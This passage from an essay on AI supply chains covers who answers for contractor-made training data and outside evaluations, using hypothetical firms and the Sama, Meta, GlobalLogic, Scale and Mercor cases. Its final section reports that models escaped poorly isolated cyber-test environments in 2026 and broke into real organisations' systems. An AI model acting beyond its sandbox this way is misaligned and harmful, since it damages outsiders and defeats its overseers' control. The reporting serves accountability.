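| Build the environment and isolate it from the internet | D to E | E |
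| Check that the prompt suits the environment | Not listed | D |
| Interpret the runs and report the result | D to E | E |
| Choose the training data and decide on release | Kept by D | D |

In the bleach case, V explains why the sentence was missing and pays for new comparisons. D explains why it never compared the two documents and retrains the model. W has nothing to correct, so V should pay W for any comparisons it has to redo.

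The record is less useful to the clinic. E accepted the duty to isolate the environment and left a connection open, so E answers for the wiped server. But if E has no insurance and only $40,000 in the bank, the clinic cannot recover most of its $300,000 from E. The clinic never agreed to the record and had probably never heard of it, so it is hard to see why the record should limit what the clinic can recover from D. It makes more sense to use the record to decide who explains and corrects the failure, and who reimburses whom afterwards, than to use it to decide whom the clinic can sue.

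### Why W's 60% is a poor measure of credit

W produced 60% of the comparisons and wrote none of the instructions. The figure is unreliable even as a measure of W's effort, because it depends on how V arranged the work. If W's workers always ranked nine answers at a time, each ranking would yield 36 comparisons, as it did for InstructGPT. If V's workers always ranked four, each ranking would yield 6. W's 30,000 comparisons would then come from about 833 rankings, and V's 20,000 from about 3,333.

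| Measure | V | W | W's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20,000 | 30,000 | 60% |
| Answers read | about 13,333 | 7,500 | 36% |
| Rankings completed | about 3,333 | about 833 | 20% |

The right figure is probably above 20%, because ranking nine answers is harder than ranking four, but below 60%, because many of the comparisons follow automatically once a worker has ranked the answers.

None of these figures reflects the instructions. One sentence about household products would have changed thousands of W's comparisons, and a better guideline might have improved the model more than another 30,000 examples. The judge in the oil spill case also considered more than who had done the physical work when he assigned Halliburton 3% of the fault. W still deserves some credit even if another firm could have done the same job, just as W would still be to blame for doing it badly.

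Many scientific journals have a more useful method, CRediT, which lists 14 kinds of contribution to a paper, including conceptualisation, methodology, investigation, data curation, validation and supervision. Authors state who did which, and can add whether a person led the task, shared it equally or supported it. D's researchers would get credit for conceptualisation and, for the guideline, lead credit for methodology. V's staff would get supporting credit for methodology, and W's workers would get credit for investigation, which includes collecting data. In the cyber test, E's engineers would get credit for investigation and much of the methodology, and D would get supporting credit for its prompt.

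CRediT assigns roles to named people rather than companies, which is awkward for contractors but better for their workers. Katya, who wrote ideal answers without learning whose model they were for, could hardly ask to be named as a contributor to it. The list also has no role for deciding to release a model, and it doesn't measure quality, so V's staff would get their methodology credit even though they had dropped the sentence.

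### Gaps and blame-passing

The main objection to dividing responsibility is that everyone can then say it lies with someone else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations, expected the next engineer to know about bias and placed the final responsibility on the client. Some teams gave the ethics work to contractors, in part because it could take a surprising amount of time.

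*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records let each company shift blame to others in the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of why people fail to establish accountability for AI, also lists outsourcing as a cause.

The interviews show how the habit works, but interviews with 27 people cannot show how common it is. They are stronger evidence against leaving duties unassigned than against dividing them in writing. One engineer said responsible AI was not part of his work because nobody had given him time to think about it. Under the drug rule, the sponsor keeps any duty that nobody lists. If D's contracts had the same rule, D could not blame V for failing to compare the instructions with the guideline, because the record did not list that duty as V's.

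This answers the objection about gaps only if D already had the duty. Drug regulations list the duties a sponsor has before it transfers any of them, such as choosing qualified investigators, monitoring the trial, and stopping it within five working days of deciding that the drug poses an unreasonable risk. The American AI laws have no similar list for training data. If no law or contract requires anyone to compare V's instructions with D's guideline, a rule that D keeps its unlisted duties does not require D to make that comparison.

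The default rule also works poorly when two pieces of work are each sound but don't fit together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from how suppliers' technologies interact, and that confidentiality may keep one supplier from warning another. Suppose D's prompt correctly lists every tool in E's environment, and a week later E adds a tool for a good reason. The list is now out of date, and D is responsible for checking it but doesn't know about the new tool. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along its chain the "accountability horizon", and they think it is often only one or two steps away. D may not know that W exists. A good record would therefore require E to report every change to the environment, and V to tell D before hiring anyone else.

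Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for monitoring how an organisation is set up and correcting it before something fails. He admits it is ironic to add more people to a problem of many hands, but their duties would be precisely defined. D could appoint someone to check every point where work passes between D, V, W and E. That person should know the work well and be free from pressure to meet the release date. Thompson warns that these aims can conflict, because the people who know most have often learned it from colleagues they depend on.

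Vague duties make it easier for organisations to pass blame to each other. If the record makes the vendor responsible for "the quality of the data", the developer can argue that it transferred all responsibility for the data, and the vendor can reply that its workers followed their instructions. A duty to include every rule from the guideline in the workers' instructions is much better, since anyone with both documents can check it.

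D may also use its bargaining power to transfer duties to V that V cannot perform. Cobbe and colleagues describe a similar practice among AI service providers, which use their contracts to claim a subordinate role under data protection law even when they decide how to use the data. The EU's Court of Justice looks at what companies do rather than what they call themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without releasing the main party from responsibility. Suppose D's record makes V responsible for preventing needless refusals in the finished model. V contributes to those refusals but can neither test nor retrain the model, so D should still have to answer for them.

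## The view that the contract should settle it

A transfer record has no force unless it is part of a contract, and on another view the contract should settle everything else as well. Before the work starts, D, V, W and E would agree who does what, who may talk about it and who pays if it goes wrong. Outsiders would then have little reason to challenge those terms.

The parties usually know the work better than a judge or lawmaker does, and they can price its risks. For example, the $5,000 second reading of V's instructions cuts the chance of a $200,000 loss from 10% to 2%, so the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $4,000. If the contract makes V pay for faulty batches, V buys the reading and adds at least $9,000 to its price to cover the reading and the remaining expected loss. If D keeps the risk, it can pay V $5,000 for the reading and expect to lose $4,000 itself, which is also $9,000.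 Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) makes the general argument that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties take the sensible precautions wherever the law first puts the loss. In practice, D also has to be able to tell whether V did the reading.

The parties also have lawful reasons for silence. A rival who read D's guideline on refusals would learn what D considers dangerous and where its model is weak. If E published its cyber tasks with their solutions, later models could be trained on them and score well without being more capable. Workers who deal with requests for poisons may not want their names online. V sells to four developers and has to keep each one's material from the other three.

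In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. According to Fortune (2025), Wang was to stay on Scale's board, although Scale was also working for Meta's competitors. Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that Google, Scale's largest client, planned to leave. Verdict repeats Reuters' figures that Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, Silva says Google reportedly wanted to keep its strategy and data from Meta. Scale told SOMO that it remains an independent company.

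OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Just after the deal, its finance chief said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had begun to do so before Meta bought its stake in Scale, because OpenAI needed more specialised data.

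These reasons for silence are much stronger grounds for withholding the contents of the work than the contractor's name. D can say that V and W made 50,000 comparisons on refusals without publishing any of them, just as OpenAI once named Surge AI and reported that company's share of a dataset. Naming a contractor does show rivals where to buy similar work and attackers whom to bribe, but developers already accept that risk when they name their evaluators.

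### What the published clauses provide

Signed contracts between developers and data firms rarely become public. Outsiders can usually see only the standard terms, without the statement of work, an attached order that sets out the tasks. For example, the customer terms of Appen (2022), a data contractor, are public because they were filed on a British government marketplace, but they leave the details to a statement of work.

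Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) is the most complete public example from a developer. It seems to suit individuals and small firms, and a large vendor would probably negotiate its own terms. The contractor assigns to Anthropic all its rights in whatever it creates for the job, including "original works of authorship".

That clause settles who owns the work but not who deserves credit for it. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can still claim authorship after selling their copyright. But American law gives this right only to the makers of certain visual art. A choice between two answers is unlikely to count as a work anywhere, though Katya's ideal answers might in some countries. Ownership clauses can be very broad. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reports that Laura Kittel, an academic, read a contract for AI training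 work as granting free rights to her existing and future papers. She asked for a change, and an AI assistant told her to accept the terms or walk away.

Anthropic's agreement forbids the contractor from disclosing anything the contractor should reasonably understand to be confidential, normally until five years after the contract takes effect. It has no separate ban on naming the client, but a contractor who can't tell whether Anthropic's name is confidential has a good reason not to disclose it. The contractor also may not do similar work for other frontier developers for a limited period.

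On blame, the agreement requires the contractor to indemnify Anthropic for losses from the contractor's carelessness or breach of contract. But it caps each side's liability at what Anthropic owes for the work in question, with no exception for the indemnity. Suppose E ran the cyber test on these terms for $60,000, and D has paid the clinic $300,000 for its wiped server. D can recover at most $60,000 from E, so it bears at least $240,000 of the loss, even if E is insured for the full amount.

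Anthropic's contractor is also an "independent contractor" that chooses its own methods. D would want the same words in E's contract, so that the clinic would normally have to claim against E. But the label doesn't bind a court, which will look at how the two firms actually worked.

The contractor needs Anthropic's written consent before it subcontracts, and it remains responsible for the people it brings in. Scale's older terms for Scale Rapid, a service for ordering labelling on demand, favour the contractor far more. They state that Scale AI "cannot control the quality of Output" and is not responsible for what its remote workers do, while the customer must describe the task accurately. If V had sold D the refusal data on those terms, D would have met its obligation, because its guideline was correct. V would cite the disclaimer about quality, and D would reply that V's own staff dropped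 the sentence on household products and that the disclaimer covers mistakes by V's remote workers, not by V itself. D has the fairer argument, but the wording about output gives V a decent chance.

Whether D could find the mistake depends on its audit rights. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) allow OpenAI to inspect a supplier's records and premises until a year after the contract ends, and require the supplier to identify critical sub-suppliers on request. With these terms, D could probably learn that W exists. But the inspections cover security, so D would need a wider clause to compare V's instructions with its own guideline.

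Some developers may hold excellent records that nobody else can see. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), which cover professional services rather than data labelling specifically, require a list of everyone assigned to a job and an update within 24 hours of any change. Anthropic's contractors must keep written records of what they create and hand over those records and any copies at the end. If V imposed a similar rule on W that also covered the task instructions, W would have to hand over its best proof that it had followed them.

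### Projects under code names

Many data workers do not know whom they are working for. Employers withhold the client's identity, the application and the purpose of the work to protect clients' trade secrets, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes a project called "Spoofy Doo" on the platform of Telus, another data contractor. The project paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security-camera footage, and Dias could not find out who the client was. She also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the American military and that Appen was one of the suppliers. Her article argues for disclosure, but she had spent a year mapping such platforms.

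Sometimes the contractor's own name is missing too. Scale ran Remotasks, its agency for training data labellers, as a separate brand and cited client confidentiality, according to a copy of a wiki article on PrivacyTools, a weak source.

The secrecy weakens the claim that everybody in the chain agreed to the bargain. A worker who doesn't know who the client is can't object to working for it, and can hardly claim credit for helping it. Secrecy may also make the work worse. Telling W's workers that D wanted harmless questions answered would have given away very little, and one of them might then have asked why they were refusing every question about a chemical.

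The same secrecy did not reliably protect the clients. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, 85 documents ran to thousands of pages, anyone with the link could open them, and some were editable. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. A contract can forbid such a leak and provide for damages, but it cannot undo the disclosure if a rival has read the files.

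Another Scale project raises doubts about how well customers know what they are buying. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes "Bulba Experts", a programme that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text written by GPT. The account doesn't establish what Google knew at the time, but if Google didn't know about these submissions, it could not have priced the risk properly.

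### People who never signed

Like the transfer record, a contract binds only the firms that signed it, so D and E cannot use one to avoid paying the clinic. Anthropic's limit on indirect losses mentions liability to "any other party", but someone who never signed has not given up any right to claim.

But D and E can agree on too little care, because the price they negotiate leaves out the clinic's losses. Suppose an independent check of E's network costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of an escape from 1% to 0.1%. The check is worth doing, because it saves the clinic an expected 0.009 × $300,000, or $2,700. But if D and E expect an escape to cost them only $50,000 between them, the check saves them $450, so they skip it. Coase's argument fails here because the clinic had no chance to bargain. Nobody could have known beforehand whose server the model would reach.

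Contract law does allow D and E to protect outsiders better. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a contractual promise made for their benefit, and American courts have a similar doctrine. D and E could promise to compensate anyone whose computer their test damages, but they have little reason to do so.

The public's claim to an explanation doesn't depend on the contract either. If D's system card misleads readers about a catastrophic risk, D cannot defend itself by saying it promised E to keep the details confidential. But confidentiality terms can still delay the explanation. OpenAI's professional services terms forbid a contractor from telling a regulator or anyone else about a security incident involving confidential data or OpenAI's systems, unless OpenAI directs the contractor to or the law requires it. If E had agreed to similar terms and no law required notice, the clinic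 might have to work out what happened from its own logs. E's contract might also give D power over what E publishes about the test.

Even the parties to a contract may not have consented freely. Silva found data contractors that drew between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. A contractor this dependent on one client may accept an indemnity it could never pay rather than risk losing that client. The CWA, an American union, objects that confidentiality agreements keep data workers from speaking up about their work and organising to improve it.

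### Clauses that regulators could require

The best reply is that lawmakers can leave most of the contract to the parties and insist on a few clauses, as European data protection law already does. When a company has another firm process personal data, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract that gives the company a right to audit the firm, and the firm needs the company's authorisation to use a subcontractor. The subcontractor must accept the same data protection duties, and the firm remains fully liable to the company if the subcontractor fails to meet them. Such terms can also override the rest of a contract, as the data protection terms that OpenAI attaches to its supplier contracts do when the two conflict.

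Developers can impose minimum terms without a law. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct (2026) also applies to subcontractors, and it covers preference feedback and red-teaming. Suppliers must keep records showing where their data came from, and must not conceal human involvement or safety-relevant defects, or stop anyone from reporting concerns to the authorities. These are good rules, but it is up to OpenAI to enforce them, and it could overlook a breach that embarrassed it.

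For D's chain, a short list of compulsory clauses would fix a good deal.

| Required clause | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Each firm may say publicly that it did the work, without revealing the contents | W can claim its 30,000 comparisons when it bids for its next job |
| Each firm keeps a copy of the instructions it received | W can prove that V left out the sentence |
| D may compare V's instructions with its own guideline | D can find the omission before it trains the model |
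| The liability cap does not cover damage to outsiders, and E carries insurance | D can recover the clinic's $300,000 from E, not just $60,000 |
| No firm needs permission to report a danger to the authorities or to warn a victim | E can call the clinic the same day |

A clause letting an outsider check E's 200 runs later would belong on the same list. The insurance might be expensive enough to drive small evaluators out of business, so D may have to pay for it through E's fee.

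American law has only begun to regulate contract terms in this area. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks from reporting those dangers to the authorities. V's and E's staff seem to fall outside it because the developer doesn't employ them. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers to high-risk systems.

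Compulsory clauses still bind only the firms that sign them, and a regulator may never look at the contract between V and W. The GDPR deals with this by also letting injured people claim their full loss directly from any company in the chain that is responsible for the damage. The companies then divide the bill among themselves. Without a similar right, the clause that lifts E's cap would mainly help D, and the clinic would benefit only if D had some other reason to pay it.

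## Who directs the work when contractors produce training data

The three views of responsibility assume different degrees of developer control over contract work. If D wrote V's instructions, watched V's workers and calculated their pay, V would have done little more than recruit them, and D should be responsible for most of what they did. If D only placed an order and received a file, it would be fairer to hold V responsible for its own steps. If D kept control while the contract called V independent, the contract would not accurately describe their working relationship.

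A developer can decide which answers count as right without controlling what workers earn or whether they may refuse a disturbing task. Most of the evidence suggests that developers and data contractors divide control in a similar way. Control over the pace of work is harder to classify, because pace affects both the labels and the people making them. The evidence consists mainly of leaked documents, interviews and allegations in lawsuits. The Kenyan cases come closest to addressing who directs the work, but no court has yet decided that question in them after a full trial.

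### OpenAI and Sama

Sama is a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, examined Sama's work for OpenAI. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four anonymous Sama employees. The documents are good evidence about contracts and pay, but the interviews are weaker evidence about what all of the roughly three dozen people on the project experienced.

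OpenAI was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise violent, hateful and sexually abusive writing. The classifier became part of ChatGPT, where it could block such text from reaching users, and the work also helped OpenAI remove harmful material from training data. The classifier had to learn from examples labelled by people, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some graphically describing abuse, murder and suicide. Sama's workers formed three teams, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

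The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. The workers and the two companies disagree about much of what happened during the work.

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama managed pay |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | OpenAI set no productivity targets |
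| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists | Sama managed it, and OpenAI understood that it included individual sessions |

By Perrigo's figures, the most junior workers took home about 11% of the $12.50 hourly rate in OpenAI's contracts with Sama. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover its offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. A contractor with lower costs or a smaller margin might have paid workers more out of the same rate, so the rate doesn't show that OpenAI caused the low wages. But OpenAI could have made a minimum wage a condition of the contracts.

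The pace of work matters for the quality of the classifier as well as for the workers. At 250 passages a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each, and at 70 a shift, nearly eight. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which most people need about four minutes to read. If the workers are right, whoever set the pace made it almost impossible to label the longer passages carefully. OpenAI denied setting the pace, and Sama disputed the number but did not blame OpenAI.

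OpenAI seems to have made the final decisions about what the labels meant. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence when it was unclear whether a character had consented. The document that records the question contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Sama's quality analysts checked the junior workers' labels, but Perrigo does not report whether OpenAI also checked them.

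Sama ended the work because of a separate image project. In February 2022 it began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and it delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50. According to a billing document, some of them fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent additional instructions after the collection began. It stopped the image project, gave notice that it would end its other work for OpenAI, and dismissed the staff who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images in that category, had told Sama so as soon as it found out about them, and had not opened the files.

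The two companies disagree about what OpenAI asked for, but Sama was able to refuse to continue, and it left the labelling contracts eight months early. Its managers gave workers a further reason for leaving, which was TIME's 14 February investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after it was published, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The labellers had no such choice. Most moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was how they provided for their families.

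OpenAI confirmed Sama's contribution in a statement to TIME, but its practice was not to name its outsourcing partners. The public therefore learned of the workers' part in making ChatGPT safer through a leak, in an article about their treatment.

OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure and that trained staff would handle sensitive material. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because a customer in San Francisco can't supervise every shift in Nairobi and Sama marketed itself as an ethical employer. But OpenAI chose the passages and knew what was in them, so it should answer for sending dangerous material without making sure that the protections it was relying on existed. Sama should answer for the wages, the pace and the counselling.

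### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Former Facebook moderators have asked Kenya's courts to decide who employed them. Their job was to judge whether posts, images and videos could stay on the platform, not to produce training data, but the two kinds of work can involve the same contractor and much the same hazards. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes Sama as the company that did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Other Sama staff were labelling text for OpenAI at the same time.

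Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in May 2022 over working conditions. In January 2023 Sama announced it was leaving moderation. In March another 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that was taking over. They alleged that their redundancies were a sham to punish them for Motaung's case, and that Majorel was hiring replacements without considering them.

In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled on the moderators' request for temporary orders. The later appeal judgment, published by Kenya Law as *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), quotes his reasoning at length. He found that Meta was the "primary or principal" employer and Sama merely its agent. Meta owned the work and the digital workspace, imposed the rules, supervised the moderators with digital tools and based their pay on its measurements of their performance.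 Sama recruited and trained them, gave them an office and managed them as a personnel department would. Ongaya inferred most of this from how the companies behaved, because nobody had given him the outsourcing contract.

The companies described the arrangement differently. Meta pointed out that the moderators' contracts named Sama as the employer, and said it had no part in recruiting them and could not stop Sama from dismissing them. Sama accepted that it was the employer and called Meta its customer. Sama also seems to have sworn that its own managers, not Meta's, tracked the work, though the appeal judgment labels the parties inconsistently. Majorel said it set its own hiring criteria, and its lawyer argued that a court did not need to infer a hidden employer when Sama had admitted to being the real one.

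Ongaya's finding no longer has legal force, because the Court of Appeal set aside his ruling and orders on 20 September 2024. The judges held that he had reached final conclusions on disputed facts before the trial, when the evidence was incomplete and the witnesses had not been cross-examined. They deliberately did not say whether he was right about Meta. On the same day, the court dismissed Meta's appeals against decisions that it could be sued in Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline of the litigation. Meta must therefore defend the claims, but it may still win.

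The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling. In April the court ruled in the moderators' favour, according to allAfrica's news report *Kenya*, but the order it describes was procedural. It required Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination about a sworn statement made for the company. The 184 moderators' case was back in court on 19 October 2026, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that their claims had not yet been established.

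Kenya's parliament may answer part of the question before the judges do. A clause in a business bill, quoted by Tech in Africa, would make outsourcing companies liable for claims arising from their employees' contracts, and would not let them argue in defence that somebody else had benefited from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), an Italian magazine article, reports that parliament approved the changes in August 2026 and argues that they in effect free Meta from legal responsibility. The bill needed the president's assent to become law.

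The clause takes a defence away from Sama without declaring that Sama's customer owes nothing. A lawyer for Meta would still find it useful, since it identifies the contractor as the employer whom workers should sue. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, defended the bill by saying that existing law assumes a physical workplace and an appointment letter. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he said the bill would recognise people who work remotely for outsourcing firms as employees. That would help workers whom no one currently acknowledges employing. Leaders of two gig workers' groups replied, in The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, that the draft shields multinational technology companies.

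A company's admission that it employed the workers does little for them if it can't pay what it owes. The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). If they won only 1% of that, they would be owed $16 million, about four times the value of Sama's $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook.

The same report shows how much a contractor can depend on one customer. By 2026 Sama was labelling AI data for Meta instead of moderating its posts. In April Sama announced that Meta had ended a "major engagement" in Nairobi and that Sama had issued a layoff notice affecting 1,108 people. Meta's decisions could therefore put Sama's workers out of work more quickly than most of Sama's own decisions could. This doesn't make Meta their employer, since any customer can stop buying.

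Ongaya's questions about who owns the workspace, makes the rules, measures performance and calculates pay would suit training work well, but the answers would differ between projects. Moderators act on a live platform, where the client's software can record each decision, but a person who ranks answers on a contractor's website may never use the developer's systems. The InstructGPT labellers were closer to the moderators, because they took their instructions directly from OpenAI's researchers. In the bleach case, V wrote the final instructions, so D would look more like an ordinary customer.

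Even a final judgment that Meta employed the moderators would settle only what Meta owed them as workers, not who deserves credit for a dataset or who must explain why a model refuses harmless questions.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi, supplies people who rate the answers of Google's Gemini models. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had passed a new rule to these raters through GlobalLogic, changing their written guidelines. Raters could previously skip a question if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they could no longer skip such questions and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know.

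If so, Google was controlling the labels in some detail. A rater with no medical training judging an answer about a rare heart condition will produce a less reliable rating, however hard they try. The rater should not be blamed for that, and GlobalLogic should get little of the blame if it only passed the rule on. Google might have had a good reason for the change, since a layperson can often tell whether an answer is clear or follows the question, and the notes would let its engineers discount the rest.

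Control over the workers is harder to trace. Raters told the Guardian in 2025 that they had less and less time for each task. That September, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers had filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board alleging unfair dismissal, but the layoffs could also have had an ordinary commercial cause.

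Google told WIRED that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against a code of conduct. Google also told the Guardian that ratings are one of many sources of feedback and do not directly affect its models. Ratings can still shape a model indirectly through a reward model, as they did with InstructGPT, so Google's statement could be literally true and still understate what the raters do.

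### The lawsuits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

American data workers have mostly sued contractors rather than developers. Between December 2024 and January 2025, workers brought three suits against Scale AI in California. Two alleged that Scale underpaid workers and misclassified them as independent contractors. The third alleged that Scale caused psychological harm by requiring people to write and assess disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without proper support. Scale denied wrongdoing and said that workers received warnings about sensitive material and could opt out at any time. In May 2025, workers filed a similar classification suit against Surge AI, and Mercor has faced similar claims. The complaints are allegations, and a settlement would leave the facts undecided.

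Even a court judgment might not show who directed the work. California generally treats a worker as an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A firm whose business is supplying training data will find it hard to show that making training data falls outside that business. It could lose on that point alone, so the court would not need to determine who wrote the instructions.

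Suppose V's workers sue V, and V argues that it did not control them. It might show that they chose their own hours and methods. But if every comparison had to follow a 40-page guideline, V would want to say that the guideline came from D. That could help V a little against its workers while strengthening their case against D. It would also irritate D, V's largest customer, which may be one reason contractors do not volunteer evidence of a developer's control.

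### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026 Mercor disclosed a security breach, which it traced to attackers' tampering with LiteLLM, open-source software that connects programs to AI models. According to WIRED, Meta paused its projects with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI was looking into whether the breach had exposed its training material but had not stopped its projects, and it said its users' data was unaffected.

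Meta had good reason to protect its training material, but the pause also showed that Meta could stop the work. WIRED reported that people assigned to Meta's projects could not log hours until the projects resumed. They had not caused the breach, but they lost income because Meta had lost confidence in Mercor's security. If each organisation is responsible for its own steps, Mercor should have compensated them. But if Mercor treated them as independent contractors, they probably had no right to pay for hours they didn't work.

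The breach is much weaker evidence of who controls the labels, because developers would worry about a leak whether they had written the material themselves or had paid Mercor to design it.

### What studies of data workers found

For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied three platforms that hired workers in Venezuela and one outsourcing company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents from many clients and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They concluded that the instructions carried the clients' view of the world into the data, and that workers who badly needed the income rarely challenged the instructions. Performance scores and the design of the software narrowed workers' choices further.

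This finding supports the idea that clients control the labels. It also suggests that a contractor that writes none of the guideline can still reinforce that control by scoring workers on how closely they follow it. The study is limited evidence here because it predates ChatGPT and covers data for many kinds of machine learning. A doctor whom Mercor pays to write medical criteria has more freedom than someone drawing boxes around cars, and may know far more about the subject than the client does.

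The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour. That figure may not hold for the whole industry, because the union wants to organise these workers and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Surveys like this are also better evidence of working conditions than of who set them. A worker can know that a time limit has shrunk without knowing whether the contractor or the developer shortened it.

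### Records that would settle the question

The answers are least complete for the checking of quality, which is where an error like V's missing sentence ought to come to light.

| | Who wrote the instructions | Who checked quality | Who could stop the work | How the contractor's name became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Sama | OpenAI, at least in part | Sama's quality analysts; OpenAI's part is unclear | Both companies; Sama did | TIME's investigation |
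| Meta and Sama (moderation) | Meta, on the finding later set aside | Disputed | Both companies; Sama left in 2023 | Press reports and lawsuits |
| Google and GlobalLogic | Google, according to TechCrunch | Unclear | Google, by ending the contract | Press reports and workers' accounts |
| Meta and Mercor | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, which paused its projects | Press reports |

Five records would fill most of these gaps. The most useful would be the developer's dated guideline, alongside the instructions shown on the worker's screen. If the two match, the developer controlled the labels. If the contractor rewrote the guideline, it shares responsibility for its changes. A log of workers' questions would show who decided the hard cases, such as the one the Sama worker sent to OpenAI.

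Quality-control records would show whose standard applied in practice. Suppose a vendor approves 1,000 of a worker's comparisons, and the developer then rejects 300 of them because the preferred responses refuse harmless questions. The developer's standard governs, even if the contract puts the vendor in charge of quality. If the developer accepts every batch without checking it, the vendor's standard governs, although the developer is still to blame for not checking.

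An investigator tracing control over the workers would need the history of time limits and pay rates, along with the contract's terms on pausing a project or removing a worker. Suppose vendor V cut the time for each comparison from six minutes to three the day after developer D halved the price it paid V. D could hardly deny influencing that decision. If D's price hadn't changed, the decision would look like V's alone.

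Contracts keep much of the information about who directs the work confidential, some of it for good reason. A developer could still publish who wrote the instructions, who checked the work and who could stop it, and let a regulator or an independent auditor see the documents. Transparency scores don't provide this information, because they measure how much a developer discloses, not how much it controls.

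The records would not capture everything. A manager can demand faster work by phone, and a worker may follow an unwritten rule because the last person who broke it got no more tasks. Interviews therefore remain useful even where the documents are complete. For the same reason, the Court of Appeal wanted witnesses cross-examined before anyone decided who had employed Facebook's moderators.

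## Who was responsible when outside tests reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests that Irregular had built. The test machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been. Far more is on record about the outside evaluations that went wrong that year than about who directs data work. Several of the companies published their own accounts, so readers can trace many of the steps to a particular organisation.

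### What the models did

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed the complete transcripts of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. In every case Claude had to find a flag in a fictional scenario, and the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

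| Claude model | Runs | Outcome | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
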